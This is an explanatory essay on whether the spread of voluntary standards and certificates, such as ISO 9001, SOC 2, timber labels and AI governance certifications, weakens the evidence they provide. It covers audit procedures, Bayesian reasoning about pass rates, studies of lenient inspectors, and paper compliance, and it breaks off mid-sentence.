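# Does wider adoption of a safety standard weaken the evidence it demands?

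## How a standard turns evidence into a certificate

A voluntary standard is a published set of requirements that an organisation may choose to meet. Companies often do so because outsiders want proof of how the company works. Buyers cannot visit every supplier's factory and members of the public cannot visit any, so both rely on documents such as certificates, auditors' reports and labels. Anyone who uses such a document to decide whom to trust is called a relying party.

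Adoption of a standard means the number and share of eligible organisations that hold its certificate or report, or that publish a framework under it. *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards* (Marx, Depoorter and colleagues, 2024) puts the certified share of the world's growing area above 20% for both cocoa and cotton. Wider adoption could make a certificate weaker evidence. This concern dates back at least to 2010, when *Certifiably Sustainable?*, the National Research Council's record of an American workshop on sustainability certification, noted that some systems may grow lax over time to take in more of the market, and lose consumer confidence as a result. Wider adoption could also make a certificate stronger evidence, because once buyers insist on it, the standard's owner may be able to demand more of the organisations seeking it.

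The answer matters to anyone who relies on a certificate instead of checking for themselves. Private and public buyers use certificates to ISO 9001, a quality management standard, to select suppliers and decide who may tender for contracts, according to the International Accreditation Forum's *What are the expected outcomes for accredited certification to ISO 9001* (2021). If the certificate has become less reliable, those buyers are taking risks they do not know about. Companies that build AI systems now face a similar demand for proof. They can obtain certificates for how they govern their work, and some publish their own safety frameworks, which most outsiders cannot test.

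### The chain behind one certificate

A hypothetical firm makes brakes for delivery vans. A van manufacturer will buy only from suppliers with an ISO 9001 certificate, so the firm sets out to get one.

The process starts with the standard's owner, here the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes and revises the text. ISO does not audit anybody, and it tells companies that it issues no certificates and that nobody may use its logo in connection with certification. At this stage the brake maker pays only for a copy of the standard. Standards bodies sell their texts, and an American online store, for example, sells BSI's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the British edition of the rules for bodies that certify products. Owners of sustainability standards have also had other funding. The National Research Council found that charities and foundations heavily subsidised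 many of the programmes that existed in 2010.

The firm then needs a certifier, which audits an organisation against a standard and issues the certificate. Certifiers of management systems have their own rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and an accreditation body, usually a national one, checks whether they follow it. This approval and supervision of certifiers is called accreditation, and the certifier pays the accreditation body for its assessments. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated is at the top of the structure. It took over the role of the International Accreditation Forum on 1 January 2026, according to *Global ACI* by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

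ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves accreditation up to the certifier and adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Two ISO 9001 certificates can therefore look much alike even though an accreditation body supervises only one of the certifiers. To tell them apart, a reader has to look for the accreditation body's symbol or search CertSearch, the international database of accredited certificates.

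A change in the standard passes slowly down the same chain. ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. Global ACI gave accreditation bodies until 31 March 2027 to be ready for it and certifiers until 30 June 2027 to submit their plans. From 31 March 2028, every new accredited certificate must refer to the 2026 edition. The transition takes three years, and for most of that time certificates to both editions will be in circulation.

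For most companies, the largest payment in the chain is the one the brake maker now makes to its certifier. The firm chooses the certifier and can go elsewhere next time. Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2016), cites the certifiers' own rulebook, which describes the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality. The rules allow the fee but add restrictions. A certifier may not certify a management system on which it consulted. ACCREDIA also recommends that an audit team do no more than three audits in a row at the same organisation. Other situations are acceptable if the certifier addresses them in a risk analysis, including that of a small certifier that depends on keeping every client. The committee that drew up the recommendations doubted its own reach over certifiers that get a sizeable part of their revenue through a single consultancy, remarking that it is "too easy to avoid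 controls".

The fee also affects small details, such as how long a certificate lasts. Some European certifiers had been issuing certificates for one year at a time, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. In March 2026 the association of European accreditation bodies ruled that a certificate must show the full three-year cycle (European Accreditation, 2026).

The van manufacturer, at the end of the chain, reads the result but doesn't pay the certifier or have a contract with it. On request, the certifier must confirm whether a certificate is valid and what it applies to, but it must keep nearly everything else it learns confidential unless the client agrees to release it. The audit report goes to the brake maker. A relying party that suspects a problem can complain, and Marx and colleagues describe complaints from outsiders as a second, bottom-up check alongside the audits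 in sustainability schemes. For ISO standards, the complaint should go first to the certifier that issued the certificate.

### What the auditors do

Audits follow much the same routine everywhere because accredited certifiers all work to the same rules. The Philippine Accreditation Bureau (PAB) uses its *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) to examine certifiers against those rules, clause by clause.

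A first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the brake maker's documents and judge whether the firm is ready. In stage 2, they go to the plant, interview staff, watch the work and look through records to find out whether the firm runs the system it has described on paper. People who did not take part in the audit must then decide whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return in the first and second years for a surveillance audit of part of the system, and in the third year for a recertification audit of the whole. European accreditation bodies read this rule strictly, requiring at least one audit in every calendar year and allowing delays only as exceptions that the certifier justifies in writing (European Accreditation, 2019). The decision after a surveillance audit requires less review than the first certification decision.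 If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certifier can usually keep the certificate in force without a second person reviewing the case.

The certifier agrees the audit dates with the client in advance and names the auditors, and the client may object to a particular auditor for a valid reason. Unless the two sides arrange otherwise, a guide, often a company employee, accompanies each auditor around the site. These arrangements have sensible purposes, such as keeping people safe on a factory floor and ensuring that the right staff are present, but the advance notice also gives the company time to tidy up.

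Auditors check only some of the records and talk to only some of the staff. If a company does the same work at many sites, they may visit only some of them. The audit report has to include a disclaimer that the audit was based on sampling. If the company passes, the van manufacturer therefore has direct evidence only about what the auditors examined and has to infer the rest.

Every certificate has a scope statement, which lists the activities, products and sites it covers. If the brake maker's certificate covers only the manufacture of brake pads at one plant, it is no evidence about the brake discs the company makes at another. A logo on a website seldom shows the scope.

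When auditors find that the company fails a specific requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. A major nonconformity is one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before granting the certificate. If the certifier cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. So a newly certified company may well have known faults that it has promised to correct, and the van manufacturer will not normally learn what they are.

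### Process evidence and outcome evidence

Suppose the auditors ask the brake maker how it tests its products. The firm can show them a written test procedure and a signed, dated log proving that the tests took place. Both are process evidence, meaning proof that procedures exist or that people follow them. The stopping distance the firm measured in the tests is outcome evidence, which is proof of a result. The log is stronger evidence than the procedure alone, since anyone can write a procedure and never use it. But a firm with a perfect log can still make bad brakes, for instance if the test is too gentle or if staff record only that they ran the test, not how the brake performed.

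A certificate for a management system rests mostly on process evidence. ANAB, the American accreditation body, describes such a certificate on its *ISO/IEC 17021-1* page as one means of assurance that an organisation has implemented a system. The brochure *ISO 9001 in the supply chain* (2023) warns buyers that conformity to ISO 9001 does not replace a statement that the product itself conforms, and it leaves buyers to specify what they want from the product. Similarly, a certificate to ISO 22000, the food safety management standard, does not certify any food. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* adds that a certified company may still have to recall products, and that the certifier has not verified full compliance with the law.

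Auditors of management systems sometimes see results. In stage 2 they look at how the company measures its performance against its own objectives, and the stopping distances may well be in the file. But ISO 9001 doesn't set a distance that the brake has to achieve. The National Research Council drew this distinction between prescriptive standards, which fix the level to reach, and systems-based standards, under which the user typically defines both the baseline and the goal. IAF and ISO wrote *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* to try to get certifiers and accreditation bodies to concentrate on the outcomes that customers expect.

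Sustainability standards are usually more closely tied to outcomes, because many of them prescribe particular practices in a forest or on a farm. But following those practices may not produce the intended result. Marx and colleagues review one study that found that certification by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs the best-known timber label, had no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico, and another that found it slowed the conversion of native forest into plantations in Chile. The label was the same in both countries, so a buyer could not have told from it which result applied to the timber.

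### Certificates, attestation reports, labels and frameworks

Companies also offer as proof some documents that don't come from the chain described above. A certificate is a certifier's statement that an organisation meets a standard, and an organisation either gets one or doesn't. An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion on claims the company makes about itself. It runs to many pages and can include reservations. The accountant is bound by the rules of the accounting profession, and no accreditation body is involved. A product label is a mark on the goods themselves. The rules for ISO 9001 forbid certified companies to use the certifier's mark in that way, because shoppers would take it as a judgement on the product. A company's own published framework is a promise about its conduct, in wording the company chooses.

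Five examples recur in the debate about whether adoption weakens evidence:

- ISO 9001 is a standard for how an organisation manages the quality of its work, whatever it makes or does.
- SOC 2 is a type of attestation report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as the security of its customers' data.
- A timber label such as FSC's is a mark that companies may put on wood and paper goods after certifiers have audited the forest and the firms that handle its wood.
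- ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation governs its AI work, and a certificate to it is not a finding that any given AI system is safe.
- A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

They differ most in who sets the requirements and who checks them.

| Document | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | What a relying party can read |
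|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate (ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 42001) | ISO | A certifier, with or without accreditation | The certificate, with its scope and dates |
| Attestation report (SOC 2) | The American accountants' institute sets the criteria; the company designs its own controls | An accounting firm | The report, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| Product label (FSC timber) | The label's owner | A certifier | The mark on the product, and often a public summary of the forest audit |
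| Frontier safety framework | The developer | The developer, unless it invites outsiders or a law requires them | The framework, and whatever test results the developer publishes |

The company being examined normally pays for the check in the first three rows, but the last row may not involve an outside check.

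## What can weaken, and why adoption might weaken it

People who disagree about whether a standard has declined are often measuring different things. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found this in a long debate over whether competing forestry labels weaken or strengthen each other's requirements. Scholars had reached opposite conclusions, often because they defined strictness differently.

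The claim that adoption weakens evidence can mean three things. The text of the standard may require organisations to do or show less. Auditors may apply the standard less strictly, by examining less, spending less time or letting more pass. Or a pass may be less informative, so that learning an organisation has passed should change a reader's estimate of it less than before.

### How each can change alone

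TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, required its members to let people unsubscribe from their emails. American law already required this, as Edelman (2009) points out in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. If TRUSTe had deleted the rule, it would have demanded less in writing, but its reviewers could still have checked for the unsubscribe link, and visitors would have lost almost nothing.

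Applied checking can also change on its own. Suppose the brake maker's certifier spends half a day of each audit reading the client's quality policy, and every applicant, good or bad, has bought the same policy from one consultant. If the certifier drops that half-day, neither ISO's text nor the information in a pass changes, because nobody could use the policy to tell a good firm from a bad one.

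Most cuts in checking do more harm, and they can cancel out a stricter written standard. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits for cars. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the new limits took effect. The test results also broke sharply at the legal limit, as one would expect if inspectors were nudging bad readings under it. A conference paper, *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compares the rules of more than 400 programmes and argues more generally that weak monitoring lets members shirk even where the standard is strong.

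A change in who applies can be enough to make a pass less informative, even if the standard's text and the audit stay the same.

### What a pass is worth

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence, to work out what a certificate should mean to its reader. For a firm that is either sound or poor, the formula is:

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(pass | sound) × P(sound) + P(pass | poor) × P(poor)]

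The chance that a firm is sound, given that it passed, is the number of sound firms that pass divided by the number of all firms that pass.

Suppose, using invented figures, that sound firms pass an audit 95% of the time and poor firms 30% of the time. If 800 of 1,000 applicants are sound, 760 sound firms and 60 poor ones pass, so a certified firm has a 93% chance of being sound. If the standard spreads and only 500 of 1,000 applicants are sound, the same audit passes 475 sound firms and 150 poor ones, and that chance drops to 76%. If the audit also becomes easier, so that poor firms pass 70% of the time, the chance drops to 58%.

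| Situation | Sound applicants | Poor firms' pass rate | Chance that a certified firm is sound | Applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few adopters | 80% | 30% | 93% | 18% |
| Wide adoption, same audit | 50% | 30% | 76% | 37.5% |
| Wide adoption, easier audit | 50% | 70% | 58% | 17.5% |
| Wide adoption, much stricter audit | 50% | 7.5% | 93% | 48.75% |

To get back to 93% with the weaker pool, the certifier would have to pass only 7.5% of poor firms, a quarter of the original rate, without failing more of the sound ones. So even if a certifier keeps its audit unchanged, its certificates may deserve less trust.

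The unchanged audit still distinguishes sound firms from unsound ones as well as it did before. With either pool of applicants, a pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is sound by 95/30, or about 3.2. But buyers have lost the information that a firm's decision to apply used to give them. Suppose half of all firms in the trade are sound. When 80% of applicants were sound, learning that a firm held the certificate should have raised a buyer's estimate that it was sound from 50% to 93%. Once applicants are no better than the trade as a whole, it should raise the estimate only to 76%, and all of that increase comes from the audit.

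Wide adoption also makes a missing certificate stronger evidence that a firm is unsound. If 100 of the trade's 1,000 firms apply and 80 of those are sound, about 46% of the firms without a certificate are sound, since most of them never applied. If all 1,000 apply and face the original audit, only 7% of those without a certificate are sound. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid the worst suppliers could therefore gain from wide adoption even as each certificate becomes less reassuring.

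The formula implies that a certificate should raise a reader's estimate only if sound firms hold it more often than poor ones do. Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites, using automated ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious. The result held, though less strongly, when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test. SiteAdvisor looked for things such as junk mail and unwanted advertising software, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, so many of the untrustworthy sites with seals may have followed the rules. Edelman defends the measure by arguing that these are the things users care about.

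TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous because, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and every certified site had to change something first. But a refusal rate alone doesn't show how likely certified firms are to be sound. In the table, the certifiers in the first and third rows refuse almost the same share of applicants, 18% and 17.5%, yet the chance that a firm they certify is sound is 93% for the first and 58% for the third. A reader would also need to know which applicants were refused. The changes TRUSTe required are a better answer, because a poor applicant that has to reform before it gets the seal may no longer be poor.

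### The argument in four premises

The argument that adoption weakens evidence rests on four independent causal claims. Each could be true of one standard and false of another.

| Premise | What it would weaken | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth brings in applicants with weaker practice | Information in a pass, even with the same text and audit | Late joiners whose practice on joining is as good as that of the early ones |
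| Once a certificate is an entry ticket, relying parties check that it exists and stop reading it | Applied checking, because careful audits no longer win a certifier any business | Buyers who still turn down certificates with the wrong scope or from lax certifiers |
| Certifiers compete on price and speed | Applied checking | Repeat inspections that find no more missed faults where certifiers are many than where they are few |
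| Owners of standards need members and soften the text | Written demand | Successive editions that keep or raise their requirements as membership grows |

**Weaker applicants.** Later applicants may be weaker because a company that already does what a standard requires can join early and cheaply, while one that joins later may be doing so because everyone else has. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, tested this idea on the Climate Challenge, an agreement in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. They compared 62 utilities that signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 that signed later and 49 that never did. The early joiners cut their emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than the non-members did. The late joiners did not, and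 they had invested less in air pollution controls beforehand than either of the other groups. Members as a whole did no better than non-members.

That fits the premise well, but the Climate Challenge was a weak test of what happens under a certificate. It had no audit and no penalties, and utilities set their own targets, so nothing stopped a poor performer from joining. There were also only twenty-one late joiners. Good performers do not always join first, either. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite studies of other voluntary programmes in which firms with poorer environmental records were more likely to join, because they were under more pressure. If such firms join first, growth could improve the pool of members. Scholars have also asked whether companies that join for show may later become sincere. *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* sets out a disagreement over whether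 close scrutiny helps or hinders that change.

Nine months after the Climate Challenge began, the Council on Economic Priorities, an American non-profit, named Virginia Power among the country's dirtiest companies, partly because the utility had not joined the programme. Joining would have answered that complaint whether or not the company cut its emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho were puzzled that outsiders paid so little attention to how members performed.

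Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model this idea using credit ratings. Investors read ratings for information, but regulators also use them to decide what banks and insurers may hold, which makes a high rating valuable even if nobody believes it. In their model, such a rule always increases the volume of highly rated securities, but it can make ratings either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by inflating its ratings than by gathering information, and the ratings stop being informative. So adoption probably weakens the evidence only where certification is valuable enough, and a modest preference for certified suppliers may do no harm or even help.

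If certificates become worthless, buyers should ignore them, and companies should then stop paying for them. Edelman argues that this may not happen because some people learn slowly, judging a seal by the sites that carried it years ago, and others never learn. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and later members benefited from their reputation. *Green Clubs*, an economic model of environmental certification, leaves open whether consumers can infer that a scheme has grown too large for its standard to be credible. If they can, their distrust would limit the scheme's growth.

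Readers may also stop reading certificates because they already distrust the checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting plants have to hire an environmental auditor every year and send the report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the regulator's review was mostly a formality because it believed the reports were inaccurate. Here the bad checking came before the inattention. The premise needs the inattention to come first, so finding that nobody reads a certificate is not enough to support it.

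**Competing certifiers.** Wider adoption increases demand for audits, which may draw in more certifiers, and a company that dislikes one can switch to another. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of this kind of competition on a test with uniform written rules, using 28 million vehicle emissions inspections at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

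Comparisons within the study make better cars an unlikely explanation. There was no such effect at garages that served only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, or among luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. Competition had an effect for cars built before 2001, which garages could pass more easily by tampering with the car's computer, but almost none for newer cars. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

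Each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile added only about 0.1 of a percentage point to the pass rate for ordinary cars. But an overall pass rate is a poor guide, for the same reason that TRUSTe's refusal rate was. If one car in ten should fail, and all the extra passes go to those cars, each competitor raises a bad car's chance of passing by a full percentage point. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that suggest garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail.

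Price competition can do similar damage. In Gujarat, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but auditors and plants said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. For most plants, the lower prices would not have covered the cost of taking the readings and having a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were presumably making numbers up. Duflo and colleagues found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. This is evidence about what happens when the client pays and auditors undercut each other, but because the audits were compulsory, it cannot show that the problem grew with adoption. Accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports also depend on fees from the companies they examine, though those companies choose to have the report.

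**Softer texts.** A standard's owner that wants more members has a reason to soften its requirements only if strict ones deter applicants, and the evidence that they do is weaker than one might expect. In *Adoption and diffusion of environmental and social standards*, Castka and Corbett (2016) collected data on 41 labels and expected to find that the stricter ones had spread less, but strictness made no clear difference. Labels with better governance had spread further.

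This somewhat weakens the idea that owners must soften their standards to grow. But the sample contained only well-established labels, so it would have missed any label so strict that nobody joined. The study also compared different labels only once, so it cannot show what happened to any of them when the owner changed the rules. Castka and Corbett acknowledge that a causal claim would need data on the same labels over time. Successive revisions of timber, palm oil and coffee labels provide some of that data.

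### Other explanations for the same decline

If a standard's certificates have become less reliable as it has spread, the cause may be the standard's age rather than its wider adoption. Over time, companies learn what auditors look for, consultants reuse the documents that worked last time, and the standard's text may miss risks that have emerged since it was written. All of that can happen while the number of certificate holders stays flat.

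TRUSTe's record is a good illustration, because its membership grew quickly and then levelled off. Edelman reconstructed its membership lists from 1998 to 2006 and counted the untrustworthy sites on each:

| Date | Certified sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | 61 | 0% |
| January 1999 | 319 | 2.2% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2001 | 1,550 | 2.3% |
| January 2003 | 1,208 | 2.2% |
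| November 2004 | 1,172 | 3.0% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The untrustworthy share of members rose over time, as Edelman predicted, but it didn't follow membership growth closely. In 1999 membership more than quadrupled and the share fell slightly. Between January 2000 and January 2006 the share nearly doubled, while membership rose by only 6%. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he applied each site's current rating to every year. Any change in the share therefore comes from sites joining and leaving. Between 2000 and 2006, weaker sites replaced stronger ones without TRUSTe growing much. The numbers are also small, with only seven untrustworthy sites on the list in January 1999.

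Automation can produce the same decline. Software that drafts policies and gathers records makes process evidence easier to produce for sound and poor firms alike. If it arrives while a standard is spreading, it may help poor firms pass more often, regardless of how many others hold the certificate. It may also cause some of the spread, since a certificate that is easier to get attracts more applicants. Automated checks can be gamed too. In 2004, New York introduced a computerised emissions test for cars built since 1996, and mechanics learned to pass it by clearing fault codes.

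A scandal, however, can make a standard seem to have just declined when it was always that bad. In 2004, after users complained, TRUSTe investigated a company called Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy. A count of known failures would have risen then, although the fault in the checking was older. Popular standards are especially prone to this error, because journalists and prosecutors have more reason to look at them.

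The most awkward possibility is that lax standards spread because they are lax. Widely held standards would then be weak even though growth had not weakened them. BBBOnLine, a rival to the privacy seal TRUSTe, ran detailed checks on applicants and built up a backlog. Of its certified sites in Edelman's data, 284 were trustworthy and three were not. It had issued only 631 certificates when it was still accepting applicants, and it later closed to new ones. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own statements and had more than twice as many members. At first it had required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said, so its written demand was already low before it grew. Two seals are weak evidence, and Castka and Corbett's 41 labels show no such pattern, but the example shows why simply comparing large standards with small ones could mislead.

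### Studies that could tell them apart

One design compares early and late adopters. To work well, it needs a measure of each company's performance from before it joined. Without that, a researcher cannot tell whether late joiners were weaker to begin with or gained less from joining. It also needs a group of companies that never joined, so that the researcher does not mistake an industry-wide improvement for an effect of the standard. Delmas and Montes-Sancho had both. The researcher should also measure companies after they have held the certificate for the same length of time, because a firm in its first year may still be putting changes into practice.

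A comparison within one standard cannot fully separate the effect of wider adoption from the effect of the standard's age, because companies that join late always join an older standard. Researchers can separate the two by comparing places or industries where the same standard spread at different speeds. If certificates lose value at the same rate where few companies adopted the standard and where nearly all did, age is the better explanation. Some research on early and late adopters of ISO standards includes outcome data, which makes it more useful than surveys of why companies joined.

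Researchers can check whether owners soften their standards by coding successive versions of the text. Judge-Lord and colleagues did this for the Forest Stewardship Council's American standard and its industry-backed rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, between 2008 and 2016. They used a list of 48 issues from an outside report so that they wouldn't choose only issues that had changed. For each issue, they asked whether the standard covered it, whether it set a firm requirement and, where they could compare levels, how demanding that requirement was. One such level is the largest area a company could clear at once.

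Keeping these separate matters because a text can grow longer without requiring more of anyone. Both standards gained firm requirements over the period, but those added by the industry-backed programme were less likely to cost companies money, and many may have benefited them. Comparing the date of each revision with membership figures would also help test for reverse causation, because if the text was already lenient before the members joined, growth did not make it so. The method cannot detect changes in auditing, which Judge-Lord and colleagues did not study.

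Re-inspection is the most direct way to study applied checking. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues sent an independent agency, unannounced, to a random sample of audited plants, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Comparing the readings shows how often an auditor passes a plant that should fail. This rate matters most in the Bayesian example, and certifiers' own statistics leave it out. Because the sample is random, a scandal elsewhere does not distort the results.

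The team also ran an experiment on 473 plants. For half of them, it assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, re-checked a fifth of the readings and, in the second year, tied the auditor's pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The same pattern appeared among auditors working under both systems at once, so their incentives changed the reports. Because the experiment tested all four changes together, it did not measure how much each one contributed.

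To study the effect of adoption, researchers would have to repeat such re-inspections where few companies hold a certificate and where many do, or at several points as a standard spreads. That is feasible for a smokestack, where a second inspector can repeat the reading. It is much harder for ISO 9001, which sets no level of performance to measure. A second auditor at the brake maker's plant could only judge whether staff follow the procedures, and might disagree with the first for reasons other than leniency.

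## Late adopters and paper compliance: ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

ISO published its first ISO 9000 quality standards in 1987, according to *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000Certifications*. In 1996 it added ISO 14001, which takes a similar approach to environmental management. Few voluntary standards have spread as widely or for as long. If growth brings in applicants with weaker practice, the effect should therefore be visible among companies certified to ISO 9001 or ISO 14001.

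### How far the two standards have spread

ISO's surveys found about 28,000 ISO 9000 certificates worldwide at the start of 1993 and more than a million at the end of 2009. Later totals are hard to interpret.

| End of year | ISO 9001 certificates | Change in counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 409,000 | |
| 2009 | about 1,065,000 | |
| 2017 | about 1,059,000 | |
| 2018 | about 879,000 | ISO separates certificates from sites |
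| 2022 | 1,265,216 | |
| 2023 | 837,978 | |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | The count comes from the accreditation bodies' shared database |

The total number of certificates fell by a third in 2023 and rose by 76% the year after. It is unlikely that hundreds of thousands of companies gave up their certificates and then came back. ISO gets its figures from accredited certifiers, and ISO (2017) attributed earlier fluctuations to changes in how many of them took part. According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), the 2024 figures came from the certificate database, which may include certificates that earlier surveys missed. The long rise up to 2009 is real, but comparing the quality of certified firms with the yearly totals since 2017 would mostly reflect changes in how the survey was done.

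One certificate can cover several sites, so ISO (2021) publishes counts of both. The 1.27 million ISO 9001 certificates in ISO's 2022 table covered 1.67 million sites, and the 1.47 million in 2024 covered 2.32 million. ISO 14001 had 676,232 certificates in 2024, covering 1.18 million sites.

China makes the worldwide figures even harder to use. Mesopartner, a consultancy, calculated that China had 31.7% of all the certificates in ISO's 2019 survey but only 23.1% of the sites, so a Chinese certificate covered, on average, about a quarter fewer sites than the world average. China's share of certificates is so large that lax auditing there would make the average certificate less informative even if nothing had changed elsewhere, but the counts alone don't show that auditing there is lax. Mesopartner's doubts were about the data. It noted that certificates to ISO 50001, the energy management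 standard, rose by 0.9% between 2018 and 2019 while the number of certified sites fell by 10.8%.

The world total is also a poor measure of the pressure on any one company. Any organisation can apply for ISO 9001, so even a million and a half certificates is a small share of those eligible. But if nearly every supplier in the brake maker's trade has a certificate, the firm has little choice but to get one. The premise about weaker applicants concerns the share of firms certified within a trade or a country, which ISO's headline totals leave out.

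### Fewer required documents

ISO 9001 now requires far fewer documents than it did when it was new. The 1994 edition had twenty sections and demanded written procedures under most of them. In 2000 ISO cut the list to a quality manual and six procedures, covering documents, records, internal audits, faulty products, corrective action and preventive action. The 2008 edition kept that list, and the 2015 edition dropped all of it. A company must still write down its quality policy, its objectives and the scope of its system, and must keep records of many activities, but it decides how much else to document.

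The 2026 edition, now current, continues in the same way. It mostly clarifies the existing text, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, and many people had expected more. The new requirements concern quality culture and ethical behaviour, particularly among leaders. ISO also separated risks from opportunities and strengthened the rules on managing change. A company with a working system will not have to rebuild it.

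Many of the documents previously required probably didn't help distinguish good firms from bad ones, since a poor firm could buy the same quality manual as a good one. Dropping the manual requirement therefore does little to weaken the evidence, and it may give auditors more time on the factory floor.

Records are different, because a firm has to keep producing them. If a company has no written procedure for testing brakes, the auditor can no longer compare what staff do with it. Instead, the auditor has to ask several people how they test a brake, watch them do it and judge whether the method is adequate. A skilled auditor may learn more this way, but a weak or hurried one has less evidence to work with than before. The 2015 edition therefore relies less on written requirements and more on auditors' checks, and whether it weakened the evidence depends on how well auditors carry out those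 checks.

ISO kept more of the paperwork in ISO 13485, its quality standard for medical device makers, which still requires a quality manual and formal, documented risk management (MedDeviceGuide, *ISO 13485 vs ISO 9001*). ISO 13485 had 31,215 certificates in 2024, about one for every 47 to ISO 9001. The difference in paperwork is consistent with owners loosening the text of a widely used standard, but a simpler explanation is that ISO 9001, unlike ISO 13485, has to suit hairdressers as well as factories.

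The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that ISO softened its standards to encourage growth. ISO made its first large cut in 2000, when the number of certificates was climbing steeply, and its second in 2015, when the total had been roughly flat for six years. ISO 14001 has recently moved in the opposite direction. ISO published a new edition on 15 April 2026, partly to keep up with concerns such as climate change and biodiversity, according to ANSI. TÜV SÜD, a large certifier, told the trade magazine Elevator World that the revision makes climate change a mandatory part of planning and increases the documentation required across the supply chain. TÜV SÜD sells audits to the new edition, so it has some interest in making the changes sound large.

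### What paper compliance is

Paper compliance is when a company holds a certificate but its daily practice differs from what it showed the auditor. Suppose the brake maker's procedure requires staff to test one brake in every fifty. They do so during each audit and in the two weeks before it, but test only one in five hundred for the rest of the year. The auditor reads an accurate log and watches a real test, but neither is representative of the company's usual testing.

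Fraud requires a false statement, such as a forged certificate or results for brake tests that nobody ran. Paper compliance and fraud can overlap, since a company that has neglected its log all year may be tempted to invent the missing pages. But a company can comply on paper without a single false entry, which makes paper compliance harder to prove than fraud and probably easier for staff to accept.

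A company can also comply honestly and achieve nothing, as the brake maker would if it ran its test all year round but the test was too gentle. In that case the fault is in the procedure or the standard, and a more suspicious auditor might not find it.

These differences limit what most research on certificates can show. If certified firms pollute as much as others, some may be pretending to follow the standard, and some may be carefully following procedures that don't reduce pollution. Data on profits or emissions cannot distinguish the two, so a researcher has to find out what the firms do day to day.

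### When poor firms find it worth pretending

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard account of how a credential can carry information even if earning it teaches nothing. In Spence's model, employers can learn something about job applicants from their education because able people get it with less effort and expense than others, so only the able find it worth having. The same argument applies to certificates. A sound brake maker already tests its brakes, so it only has to organise its records and pay for the audit, while a poor one has to change how it works. If the certificate is worth more than it costs the sound firm but less than it would cost the poor one, only sound firms will get it.

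Paper compliance breaks this because it gives the poor firm a cheaper way to get certified. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sound firm pays $20,000 to get certified. A poor firm can spend $100,000 on reform and be sure to pass, or spend $30,000 on paperwork and a tidy-up and risk failing the audit. If the certificate brings in $100,000 of extra profit and half of the firms that pretend pass, pretending nets $20,000 on average (half of $100,000, less the $30,000), while reforming nets nothing.

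| Value of the certificate | Chance that a pretender passes | Average gain from pretending | Gain from reforming | What a poor firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 50% | –$5,000 | –$50,000 | Stays out |
| $100,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $0 | Pretends |
| $150,000 | 50% | $45,000 | $50,000 | Reforms |
| $150,000 | 70% | $75,000 | $50,000 | Pretends |

If V is the value of the certificate and p is the chance that a pretender passes, a poor firm that wants the certificate does better to reform when

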